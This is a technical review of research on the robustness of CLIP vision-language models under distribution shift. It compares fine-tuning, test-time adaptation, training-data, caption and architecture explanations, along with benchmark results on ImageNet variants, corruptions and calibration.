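Newer fine-tuning methods mostly try to preserve that arrangement during training instead of repairing it afterwards. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) introduce DiVE, which runs a separate set of captioned images through both the original CLIP and the copy being fine-tuned. It penalises the copy unless all its image and caption embeddings have moved from the original ones by nearly the same amount in the same direction, so the embeddings can shift as a group but keep their relative positions. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, plain fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 58.7% to 54.9%, whereas DiVE raised it to 63.2% and reached 82.5% on ImageNet. DiVE scored below the zero-shot model only on ImageNet-R, by 0.4 points. *Quantifying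 and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) instead penalises the complexity of the function the model computes, and reports gains on ImageNet and the same five shifted sets.

Another line of work, test-time adaptation, adapts CLIP to the test images as they arrive, without labels. The best-known method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), makes many altered copies of a test image, such as crops, and keeps those on which CLIP is confident. It then adjusts the prompt to make the average prediction over these copies more confident, classifies the image, and resets the prompt. A related method, TPS, adjusts the class embeddings directly.

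Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, ran more than 20 adaptation methods in one code base because new methods had usually reported gains under their own conditions. On four natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP averaged 57.2%, TPT 59.9% and TPS, the best, 63.0%. A few methods did worse than no adaptation. Most of the benefit came from making many altered copies of each image and discarding the unreliable ones, and little came from longer optimisation. ZERO, which only takes a vote over the confident predictions, reached 60.9%, beating TPT without any optimisation.

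The best method also depended on the kind of shift. On ImageNet-C's corruptions, TPS gained only 2 points, while the best methods, which recalibrate the encoder's normalisation layers, raised accuracy from 25.5% to as much as 35.0%. Adaptation can also fail badly. When Huang and colleagues let TPT's changes accumulate from image to image without resets, early mistakes compounded and accuracy ended near 3%.

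*Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents DRC, a method that adapts CLIP without optimising prompts or weights. DRC groups the embeddings of unlabelled images into clusters and subtracts a weighted average of the cluster centres from each image's embedding to remove the effect of the images' shared style. It then lowers the scores of classes that CLIP predicts too often. DRC helped most on sketches, by 3.9 points, and slightly worsened results on ImageNet-A. The gains depend on having a whole collection of target images beforehand, which here was the unlabelled test set itself.

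All three studies used CLIP's ViT-B/16, so their results can be compared. The averages below cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, which all three included. The last column again uses Andreassen and colleagues' baseline.

| Study | Method | Trains on ImageNet labels | ImageNet | Average of four shifts | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | Zero-shot | No | 68.3 | 59.5 | +6.5 |
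| | Plain fine-tuning | Yes | 81.3 | 55.3 | +0.8 |
| | DiVE | Yes | 82.5 | 64.7 | +1.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Zero-shot | No | 66.7 | 57.2 | +7.1 |
| | TPS | No | 70.3 | 63.0 | +6.4 |
| Seol and colleagues | Zero-shot | No | 68.3 | 59.4 | +6.4 |
| | DRC | No | 70.2 | 60.9 | +6.4 |

The zero-shot rows differ by up to 2.3 points for the same model, presumably because of the prompts, so small gains between studies mean little. Methods that never train on ImageNet's labels keep nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while even a good fine-tuning method keeps less than a third. The two approaches have similar plain accuracy on shifted images. TPS beats DiVE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A but loses to it on ImageNetV2 and sketches. DiVE is 12 points ahead on ImageNet itself.

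A larger encoder improves accuracy under shift more than any of these methods. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 averages 72.0% on the same four sets without any adaptation. Raising its input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels adds 1.1 points on ImageNet but 6.7 on ImageNet-A, where objects are often small or partly hidden. The paper's own contribution, further training on long captions and edited images, improved the average over ImageNet and the four shifts by only 0.2 points at the lower resolution and 0.6 at the higher. The original 2021 model is therefore still competitive with a newer one of the same size on these tests.

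## The case that training data explains the robustness

Fine-tuning can remove robustness that a model gained in pre-training, but this does not show which part of pre-training produced it. CLIP's training differs from ordinary ImageNet training in several ways. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images, the captions used in training, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They conclude that the distribution of the images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness.

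They ruled out training set size because, in earlier work, models trained on fewer images of the same kind were less accurate but stayed on the same line. The other four causes needed new experiments.

### The same images with captions and with labels

Isolating the effect of captions requires images with both a class label and text that somebody wrote for them. Fang and colleagues built such a dataset, ImageNet-Captions, by tracing ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and collecting their titles, descriptions and tags. They recovered text for 463,622 of the 1.28 million images. The median text has 17 words, and 94% of the texts contain the name of the image's class. Many barely describe what the object looks like. For example, one picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night".

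The team trained a CLIP-style ResNet-50 on these pairs, and a classifier with the same image encoder on the same images, using ImageNet's labels instead of the text. When trained on all the images, the classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet and the CLIP-style model only 31.5%. A fair test of robustness has to use models with similar ImageNet accuracy, so the table compares the CLIP-style model with classifiers trained on fewer images.

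| Training | Share of images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Interpolating between the two classifiers gives the expected scores for a label-trained model with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The CLIP-style model scores about two points higher than expected on ObjectNet and, on average, a little over one point lower on the other three sets, so captions made almost no difference to robustness here.

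Because half a million captions might be too few to train a good text encoder, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million pairs, and trained only the image encoder from scratch. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but the model gained no effective robustness. Replacing the captions with templates such as "A photo of a {label}" raised accuracy to 50.5%, slightly above the label-trained classifier, but again added no effective robustness.

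These models classify with prompts, as CLIP does, and the caption-trained ones never used ImageNet's labels. They still have no effective robustness, so classifying with prompts isn't enough to make a model trained on ImageNet's images robust.

### Web photographs without a language model

Fang and colleagues ran the converse experiment, keeping a training set that does make CLIP robust and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They started from an image encoder trained on the photographs alone with SimCLR, which teaches the encoder to give altered copies of the same image similar embeddings and copies of different images dissimilar ones.

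To turn this encoder into a classifier, they searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes and their synonyms. They labeled each photograph whose text matched exactly one class and discarded the rest, which left 1.69 million photographs, or 11% of the collection. The labels were crude and uneven. One class had 280,351 images, another had one, and 47 classes, including guinea pig and French horn, had none. A single training pass with the classes balanced worked better than longer training, probably because longer training also fits the wrong labels.

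The resulting classifier got 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under natural distribution shift. A CLIP model with the same ViT-B/16 encoder, trained on all the photographs and captions, got 37.9% and 19.9%. Both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift. The classifier still depended on the captions for its labels, but a text search was enough to extract them. In Fang and colleagues' view, language helps mainly by letting people assemble large, varied training sets without paying anyone to label the images.

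A comparison across the two experiments points the same way. The ImageNet-Captions model with OpenAI's text encoder had practically the same ImageNet accuracy as the YFCC-trained CLIP model, 38.3% against 37.9%. Its average under shift was only 13.1% over five sets, or 15.6% without ImageNet-A, against 19.9%. Both models learned from captions, and the one with access to OpenAI's much better text encoder was the less robust. (They do differ in the image encoder.)

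### Prompts and the contrastive loss

To test the fourth candidate, Fang and colleagues varied only the prompts of a trained CLIP model, in over a hundred combinations. They used OpenAI's templates, class names alone, or class names surrounded by random words. They also took the names from different lists and averaged between 1 and 80 templates. Some variants raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect.

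Replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses can raise its effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both test sets. Zero-shot CLIP gets 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, which is 5.9 points above the baseline of Andreassen and colleagues. Replacing 30% of its answers with random classes lowers these accuracies to about 53.4% and 49.1%. The baseline accuracy on ImageNetV2 for such a weak model is only 41.0%, so effective robustness rises to 8.1 points.

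This experiment shows that CLIP's robustness does not come from the wording of the prompts. Classifying through text may still matter, because every variant used text, and class weights made from text were more robust than those Radford and colleagues fitted to 16 photographs per class. The training data could also explain that difference, since the text encoder was trained on the web collection and the photographs come from ImageNet.

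The last candidate is the contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues examined image-only methods of this family, including SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, pre-trained on ImageNet, and found little or no effective robustness. For reasons that remain unexplained, masked autoencoders pre-trained on ImageNet were somewhat more robust than the others, though still far less robust than CLIP. They learn by filling in hidden parts of an image and use no contrastive loss. Data may therefore account for most of the effect, but the training method sometimes matters too.

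### Mixing data sources

If the training distribution determines how robust a model is, different sources of web data should produce different robustness. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* by training CLIP-style ResNet-50 models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six sources: YFCC, the web collections LAION and Conceptual Captions, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, Wikipedia, and RedCaps (from Reddit).

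All six sources gave the same line on ImageNetV2. The lines differed on the other shifts, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. The carefully edited Wikipedia data had no general advantage. The pattern is similar at OpenAI's scale. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that models trained on 400 million LAION pairs match OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet and in overall robustness, but do better on sketches and worse on ObjectNet.

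Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing two training sources gives a model intermediate robustness rather than the strengths of both. When they trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting models fell on a line between those of the two sources. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the 15-million mixture, so adding the weaker source diluted the better source's robustness even with no less data from the better source than when training on it alone.

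They got the same result without mixing the data. They trained one model on each source and averaged the two models' scores for each class, and the combination fell on the same line as the model trained on the mixture. Someone considering a new source can therefore train a model on that source alone, average its scores with an existing model's, and estimate how robust a model trained on all the data would be.

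A larger training set usually raises accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests, which may be all a user cares about. But adding data from a weaker source can lower effective robustness.

### The case for captions

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) dispute Fang and colleagues' conclusion. They accept that varied images help, but argue that the contrastive loss combined with detailed captions also helps. They observe that a batch often contains several images of the same class. If a batch has ten cows, all on grass, the model can't use the grass to match captions to cows. It has to learn how the cows differ, provided the captions describe the differences. A supervised classifier is trained to give all ten the same label, so it can rely on the grass.

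They prove a version of this for linear encoders. Let y be +1 for cows and −1 for some other animal. An image has two features. The animal feature z₁ averages y but varies widely, with variance σ². The background feature z₂ varies very little, and in training it equals y with a probability p close to 1. After contrastive training, the similarity between an image and the prompt for class y′ is approximately

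$$y'\left[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_1+(2p-1)\,z_2\right]$$

The variance of the animal feature increases its weight. With σ² = 1 and p near 1, the model computes 2z₁ + z₂. For a cow on the wrong background, this sum has a mean of 2 − 1 = 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the model is correct 69% of the time. For a cow on grass, the mean is 3 and the model is correct 93% of the time. If both backgrounds are equally common in the test, accuracy is 81%, and no classifier could exceed 85%. A supervised classifier in the same setting is correct at most two thirds of the time overall, and at most one third when the background is wrong.

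The result depends on the captions. If every caption is just "cow", the term σ² disappears and both features have a weight of 1. The model then has a 50% chance of misclassifying a cow on the wrong background.

Their second mechanism works across classes. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some wolf pictures have a bare tree in the background. If the captions mention the bare tree, a contrastive model can learn that trees need not be green, while a supervised classifier is trained only on the label "wolf". In one setting where the supervised model reaches at most 60% accuracy, the contrastive model reaches 100%. But the proof requires about 3,600 classes in that setting, because the useful information about each class is spread across the other classes. So even here, captions help only if the images are varied.

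Xue and colleagues first tested the theory on a task of telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The background colour matched the digit group in 99.5% of the training images but was random in the test. Contrastive training beat supervised training when the simulated captions identified the digit, but lost this advantage when they gave only the group. Describing the exact shade of the background in the captions made little difference, as the theory predicts.

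With real photographs and captions from MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, contrastive training again gave higher effective robustness, and replacing the captions with labels reduced it. These results are weaker support than the theory suggests, partly because Xue and colleagues trained only a small three-layer network on top of frozen encoders to save computation. The contrastive models were also less accurate on images like those they had trained on, so they were only about as accurate as the supervised models on the shifted versions of ImageNet. The researchers expect the advantage to grow with more data, but did not test this.

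The two papers' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Under Xue and colleagues' theory, ImageNet-Captions should bring little benefit, because a Flickr title like "A Phone Call at Night" does not describe the phone. Fang and colleagues showed that ordinary web text adds almost nothing to robustness when the images stay the same, but they did not test careful descriptions. However, OpenAI's captions also came from the web, so it is doubtful that rich captions explain the original CLIP's robustness.

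Later comparisons suggest that any benefit from CLIP-style training itself is small. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP-style and supervised models on the same mixtures of styles from DomainNet, a collection of labelled pictures that includes clip art, paintings and sketches. The CLIP-style models were consistently but only slightly more robust. Their advantage was larger when training included the test style for some classes but not others. When training left out the test style entirely, the supervised models sometimes matched them. Supervised models also became more robust as the number of training styles grew, as the data explanation predicts.

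*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP with DINO, which learns from images alone, using models trained under identical settings. The two performed similarly on robustness benchmarks. However, the comparison used linear probing, which fits a new final layer to labelled images and removes much of CLIP's effective robustness. Linear probing could therefore have hidden a difference that would appear in zero-shot classification.

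Training on captions seems to enrich a model's image features without making its classifier robust. Crabbé and colleagues counted how many human concepts, such as objects or textures, they could find in the encoders of different models. The robust CLIP-style models encoded many concepts, but so did the non-robust models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions.

Crabbé and colleagues found one feature pattern associated with robustness. In most robust CLIP-style models, a few components of the image embedding are far larger than the rest. They measured this by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised components, which is 3 for a normal distribution. It was well above 3 in most of the robust models and close to 3 in the models trained only on ImageNet or ImageNet-Captions. The pattern may indicate robustness, but its absence doesn't rule robustness out, since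 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost the pattern but kept significant effective robustness. The cause of robustness also can't be inferred from the pattern, because the robust and non-robust models differ in their training data.

### The case for architecture

Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) offer a more recent challenge in *CLIMP*. Their model, also named CLIMP, replaces both of CLIP's Transformers with Mamba networks. A Transformer compares every image patch with every other, whereas Mamba reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a running summary. The image version scans the patches along four different paths. Shabtay and colleagues argue that comparing all pairs makes it easy for a model to pick up spurious features, while scanning favours coherent spatial structure.

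The CLIMP paper concludes that architecture can outweigh the amount of training data. It compares CLIMP with several Transformer models trained on the same 12 million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions. Its main evidence is the ImageNet-O test set, on which CLIMP scored 49.8%. The best of these Transformers, RoPE-ViT, scored 40.1%, and an ordinary CLIP-style ViT-B/16 trained on the 2 billion pairs of LAION-2B scored 42.3%.

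ImageNet-O is the wrong test for this conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues built it to test whether a model is less confident about unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones. Its 2,000 images belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a ResNet-50 confidently assigned each to one of them. A Tyrannosaurus, for example, resembles ImageNet's triceratops. The proper score is how well confidence separates unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. Shabtay and colleagues instead report top-1 accuracy, which is meaningful only if one of the available classes is correct, and none is correct for these images by design. *DataComp* (2023), a widely used benchmark for training sets, had already misused ImageNet-O by listing it among six ImageNet distribution shifts, alongside ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R.

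The results differ on the other shifts. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports the LAION-2B model's figures, except those for ImageNet-O.

| Model | Training pairs | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMP (with Mamba-2) | 12 million | 43.5 | 37.0 | 46.6 | 27.0 | 15.6 | 49.8 |
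| RoPE-ViT | 12 million | 40.7 | 34.4 | 47.8 | 27.4 | 16.3 | 40.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 70.2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 56.1 | 38.2 | 42.3 |

Without ImageNet-O, CLIMP averages 31.6% under shift and RoPE-ViT 31.5%. CLIMP is the better ImageNet classifier, so its similar average under shift does not suggest that it is more robust. The model trained on LAION-2B is far ahead on all four sets. On ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues' baseline gives the three models effective robustness of +4.5, +4.2 and +4.8 points, so neither the architecture nor the much larger training set made much difference there. CLIMP and RoPE-ViT also started from image encoders already trained on ImageNet, which makes them poor evidence about zero-shot robustness. Shabtay and colleagues have evidence that Mamba learns more efficiently from small datasets, but that is a different advantage from robustness.

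### From small experiments to full-sized models

The best-controlled experiments trained on the least data. OpenAI's CLIP learned from over 800 times as many images as ImageNet-Captions contains, and most of Nguyen and colleagues' models trained on at most 15 million pairs. A benefit of language that only appears with hundreds of millions of captions would not show up in either study. The experiment with OpenAI's text encoder partly addresses this limitation, but its image encoder still learned from fewer than half a million images.

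Cherti and colleagues' larger models allow a rough comparison of how much data and architecture matter. The table pairs models with similar ImageNet accuracy. All were trained with the contrastive loss, and the averages cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Image encoder | Training data | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Captions images, templates as text | 59.0 | 18.7 |
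| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 57.4 | 42.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 64.1 | 50.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 80 million pairs | 64.0 | 52.2 |

Of the first two models, the one trained on web data scores almost 24 points higher under shift. Their encoders also differ, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, since OpenAI's ResNet-50 also beats the first model by 5 points on ImageNetV2 with about the same ImageNet accuracy. The last two models learned from the same kind of data, and the one with the larger encoder is only 2 points better. Architecture may therefore have some effect, but a much smaller one than the training images.

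No comparison using hundreds of millions of images isolates the effect of language. Isolating it would require a supervised model trained on the same images as a CLIP-style model, with labels in place of captions. Google's BiT models come closest, because they learned from 300 million labelled images and matched CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but they used different images. The experiments also don't show which property of web data matters, for example its general variety or its inclusion of pictures in the same style as the test images.

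## The case that CLIP is less robust across a wider set of tests

The experiments on training data measured robustness on natural distribution shifts. Anyone who deploys CLIP must also consider blur, heavy compression and deliberate attacks. Results on sketches poorly predict robustness to these problems, because natural and synthetic robustness are only loosely related. Wang and colleagues therefore built RoZ (Robustness on Zero-shot), a benchmark with seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and eleven adversarial attacks, one of which writes misleading words on the images.

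They tested six of OpenAI's CLIP models. Four of the image encoders (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16) have a supervised counterpart. The other two, ResNet-50x4 and ResNet-50x16, are enlarged ResNets with no supervised counterpart.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP "leads to a significant robustness drop compared to supervised ImageNet models". On the synthetic shifts and attacks, CLIP did worse by 11.8% on average. The exception was natural shifts, where they report that CLIP improves effective robustness on every set and relative robustness on all but ImageNetV2. They suspect that overlap between training and test images explains part of this gain.

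### Natural shifts against stronger supervised models

The table gives some of RoZ's natural-shift results. The last column averages all seven sets, including the two video sets.

| Image encoder | Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of seven shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 76.13 | 62.70 | 35.05 | 22.20 | 35.77 | 0.81 | 38.1 |
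| | CLIP | 59.85 | 52.64 | 60.51 | 35.46 | 39.82 | 22.75 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 84.20 | 74.13 | 50.89 | 38.10 | 51.12 | 50.64 | 58.8 |
| | CLIP | 66.94 | 62.52 | 77.82 | 48.47 | 53.45 | 49.39 | 62.3 |

CLIP leads by an average of 9.4 points with ResNet-50 and 13.3 with ResNet-101, but by only 1.5 with ViT-B/32 and 3.5 with ViT-B/16. About a third of the ResNet-50 lead comes from ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that supervised ResNet-50s misclassified.

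The claim about relative robustness holds for the two ResNets but not for the transformers. CLIP's ViT-B/16 trails its supervised counterpart on ImageNet-A and both video sets, and CLIP's ViT-B/32 leads only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Without those two sets of drawings and artworks, CLIP would trail by an average of about 5 points with ViT-B/32 and 2.5 with ViT-B/16. CLIP's effective robustness is still impressive, since its ViT-B/16 nearly matches the supervised model on ImageNet-A despite scoring 17 points lower on ImageNet.

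The supervised transformers may also be stronger baselines because they were trained on more data. Wang and colleagues describe their supervised models simply as trained on ILSVRC 2012, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. But the supervised ViT-B/32 gets 33.6% on ImageNet-A and the supervised ResNet-101 only 2.7%, even though their ImageNet accuracies are just 2.5 points apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 models and found that transformers trained only on the 1,000 classes averaged 81% on ImageNet, while similar ones first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, averaged 84%. RoZ's supervised ViT-B/16 gets 84.2%, which is closer to the average for models with the extra data, though this evidence is circumstantial. Extra training data would matter because it also raised the share of clean accuracy that transformers kept under image corruptions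 from 69% to 75%.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared models whose extra training data is documented. The supervised ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network) were trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet, and both reached 85.5%. The CLIP versions, trained on LAION-400M, reached 67.0% and 66.3% respectively. The supervised models were more accurate on most of the robustness sets, and CLIP was more accurate only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers think the supervised models benefited from training on exactly the classes these sets use.

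On natural shifts, CLIP's advantage in plain accuracy over a well-trained supervised model of the same size is mostly limited to drawings and artworks. This does not contradict Radford and colleagues' claim about effective robustness, but a user choosing between the two models might reasonably prefer the supervised one for ordinary photographs.

### Corruptions, flips and replaced textures

RoZ's synthetic shifts include ImageNet-C's corruptions, Stylized ImageNet's altered textures, and ImageNet-P. Each item in ImageNet-P is a short sequence of frames in which a disturbance such as noise, tilt or brightness changes slightly from one frame to the next. The flip rate measures how often the model's answer changes during a sequence. It is scaled so that AlexNet, an old supervised network, scores 100, and lower is better.

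| Image encoder | Training | ImageNet-C accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept on ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P flip rate | Stylized ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 39.2 | 51% | 57.9 | 20.2 |
| | CLIP | 26.7 | 45% | 113.7 | 12.7 |
| ResNet-101 | Supervised | 44.1 | 57% | 53.0 | 24.3 |
| | CLIP | 32.1 | 51% | 98.9 | 17.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 50.8 | 65% | 35.3 | 30.6 |
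| | CLIP | 40.3 | 64% | 74.5 | 17.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 60.1 | 71% | 33.2 | 36.4 |
| | CLIP | 43.9 | 64% | 64.9 | 25.8 |

(The shares use the clean accuracies that Wang and colleagues list beside the corruption results. For CLIP's ViT-B/16 that is 68.43%, not the 66.94% they give with the natural shifts.)

On ImageNet-C, CLIP is more accurate than the supervised model in only one of 60 comparisons (15 corruptions for each of four encoders), which is snow with ViT-B/32. The size of the gap varies by corruption. CLIP's ViT-B/16 is about 16 points behind on clean images, 22 on elastic distortion and pixelation, 10 on fog, and 8 on reduced contrast. It therefore loses less accuracy to fog and low contrast than the supervised model does.

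Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does badly on ImageNet-C because its training data contain few images like these. This fits the view that training data explain CLIP's robustness, since the web has many sketches and cartoons but few photographs with a simulated frosted-glass effect. It probably also matters that ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's own validation photographs with corruptions added. What a supervised model has learned about ImageNet's typical scenes and labels therefore still helps it on ImageNet-C, while most of that knowledge is useless on ImageNet-R.

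Better prompts didn't make CLIP more robust. Wang and colleagues' variant, CLIP-Auto, starts from "A photo of a" and repeatedly swaps in the words that most reduce the error on ImageNet's training images. One search ended with "lovely picture show the". CLIP-Auto gained up to 2.6 points on ImageNet, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet stayed within a point of ordinary CLIP's for all six encoders, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R fell for all six, by up to 1.3 points. Since the search used ImageNet's labels, CLIP-Auto isn't strictly zero-shot, and the pattern resembles a very mild version of the effect of fine-tuning.

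### Whether the verdict survives a change of measure

On relative robustness, which is the plain difference in accuracy, CLIP is 10 to 16 points worse on the corruptions. Most of this gap reflects lower general accuracy, because CLIP is already 15 or 16 points behind on clean images. When models are compared by the share of clean accuracy they keep under corruption, CLIP's deficit is 1 to 7 percentage points, and even this measure tends to favour the more accurate model.

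The conclusion that CLIP is less robust mostly does not hold for effective robustness. Wang and colleagues themselves call CLIP's effective robustness "comparable" to that of the supervised models, and a few of their figures show why. A supervised ResNet-50 gets 76.1% on ImageNet and 39.2% on ImageNet-C. CLIP's ResNet-50x16 gets 70.7% and 41.4%, and its ViT-B/32 gets 63.4% and 40.3%. Both CLIP models are less accurate than the supervised ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, which would put them above any baseline that passes through the ResNet-50 and rises with clean accuracy.

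This doesn't show that CLIP's training helps, because architecture has a large effect on ImageNet-C. The supervised ViT-B/32 beats the supervised ResNet-101 by almost 7 points on ImageNet-C, though its clean accuracy is only 1.4 points higher. A fair comparison would need supervised transformers with about 65% accuracy on ImageNet, and RoZ includes none.

Low clean accuracy can't explain the flip rates of CLIP's ResNets. CLIP's ResNet-50 changes its prediction 14% more often than AlexNet, although it is about three points more accurate on ImageNet. CLIP's ResNet-101 is about six points more accurate than AlexNet and flips almost as often. So CLIP's ResNets, at least, seem to have a real weakness to small, gradual changes. The other synthetic tests support only the claim that CLIP's unusual effective robustness on natural shifts doesn't extend to synthetic ones, which is more modest than Wang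 and colleagues' headline.

Hesse and colleagues found a similar result for corruptions in a larger study, which compared vision-language models with supervised models that use the same image encoders. The vision-language models were less accurate on ImageNet (74% against 81%) but kept nearly the same share of that accuracy under ImageNet-C's corruptions (60% against 62%, not a statistically significant difference). On a mixture of sketches, artworks, silhouettes and similar images, the vision-language models kept 100% of their clean accuracy and the supervised models kept 56%.

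Hesse and colleagues divide by accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes even for ImageNet-R, which covers only 200, so the ratio of 1.00 doesn't mean that the models lost no accuracy. With RoZ's figures, CLIP's ViT-B/16 would have a ratio of 1.16 on ImageNet-R. The comparison between the two kinds of model is still informative, because the supervised models get the same advantage from having fewer classes to choose from.

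### How an average can change the winner

An average over many test sets depends on how many sets of each kind it includes. The two ResNet-50s make a good example. CLIP's is 9.4 points ahead on average over the seven natural shifts, 12.5 behind on ImageNet-C and 7.5 behind on Stylized ImageNet. (ImageNet-P has no accuracy score to include.)

| How the results are weighted | CLIP's average lead |
|---|---|
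| Each of the nine test sets counts once | +5.1 points |
| Natural and synthetic shifts count half each | −0.3 points |
| Each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions counts as a separate test | −5.6 points |

The accuracies are the same in every row, and only the weighting changes. Each weighting reflects a different guess about which images the model will be used on, and none is wrong in itself. A company that sorts scanned drawings, for example, has little reason to care about motion blur. RoZ's figure of −11.8% leaves out the natural shifts, so it doesn't measure CLIP's overall robustness.

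Averages can also hide faulty or extreme values. Wang and colleagues report a second ImageNet-P score, which measures how much a model's top five predictions change between frames. The supervised ViT-B/32 scores between 42 and 69 on nine of the ten kinds of perturbation but 189 on the tenth, shifting the image sideways, which raises its average from 53 to 67. The 189 looks like an error, since the model's flip rate for that perturbation is an unremarkable 36.

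Hesse and colleagues tried to make averaging over unlike tests more principled. For each quality i, they take the average μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over their collection of models, leaving out the top and bottom tenth. A model with score sᵢ then gets

$$\mathrm{QUBA}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the user chooses the weights wᵢ, and the sign is reversed for qualities that should be low. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a test with a wide range of scores from dominating the result. The weights remain a matter of judgement. By default, robustness to attacks, corruptions and changes of style get a third each, so all three together count only as much as the number of parameters. Someone who wants to know whether CLIP is robust would learn more from the separate scores.

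### Visual factors within ordinary photographs

In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon looked for weaknesses on ImageNet's own validation photographs, where the variations are less conspicuous than corruptions or artworks. They used ImageNet-X, in which people marked what is unusual about each picture, such as an odd pose or a partly visible object. Their extended study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), covers 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet models.

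For each of ten factors, they compared a model's accuracy on the images marked with that factor to the accuracy predicted from its overall score. This measures effective robustness one factor at a time. CLIP models did better than the others on six factors: subcategory, texture, shape, colour, smaller size and larger size. They did worse on pose and partial view, and about the same on background. Training data again made a difference, with LAION-trained models handling unusual shapes better than OpenAI's models but unusual poses and backgrounds worse.

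Vishniakov and colleagues also used ImageNet-X and concluded that CLIP makes fewer mistakes relative to its accuracy. They divided the error rate on the marked images by the overall error rate, which gave 1.19 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 1.45 for the supervised one. The overall error rates were 33.0% and 14.5%, so CLIP got about 39% of the marked images wrong and the supervised model about 21%. Both models' error rates rise by a little over six points on the marked images, so CLIP has the better ratio largely because its overall error rate is higher.

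Both studies also found that CLIP relies more on shape and less on texture than supervised models do. They used pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and counted how often a model answered "cat". This result is compatible with CLIP's poor accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, where shape is the main clue left, because shape bias measures only how often the model chooses shape when it picks one of the two cues. A model can prefer shape and still often fail to recognise the object.

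### Confidence and unfamiliar objects

Tu and colleagues also tested calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident about each of a thousand images, it gets about 800 of them right. Earlier reports of good calibration in CLIP relied mainly on OpenAI's models. Results varied among models trained on LAION, and those trained on its 80-million-pair subset were clearly worse calibrated than standard supervised models. Hesse and colleagues likewise found much larger calibration errors in vision-language models.

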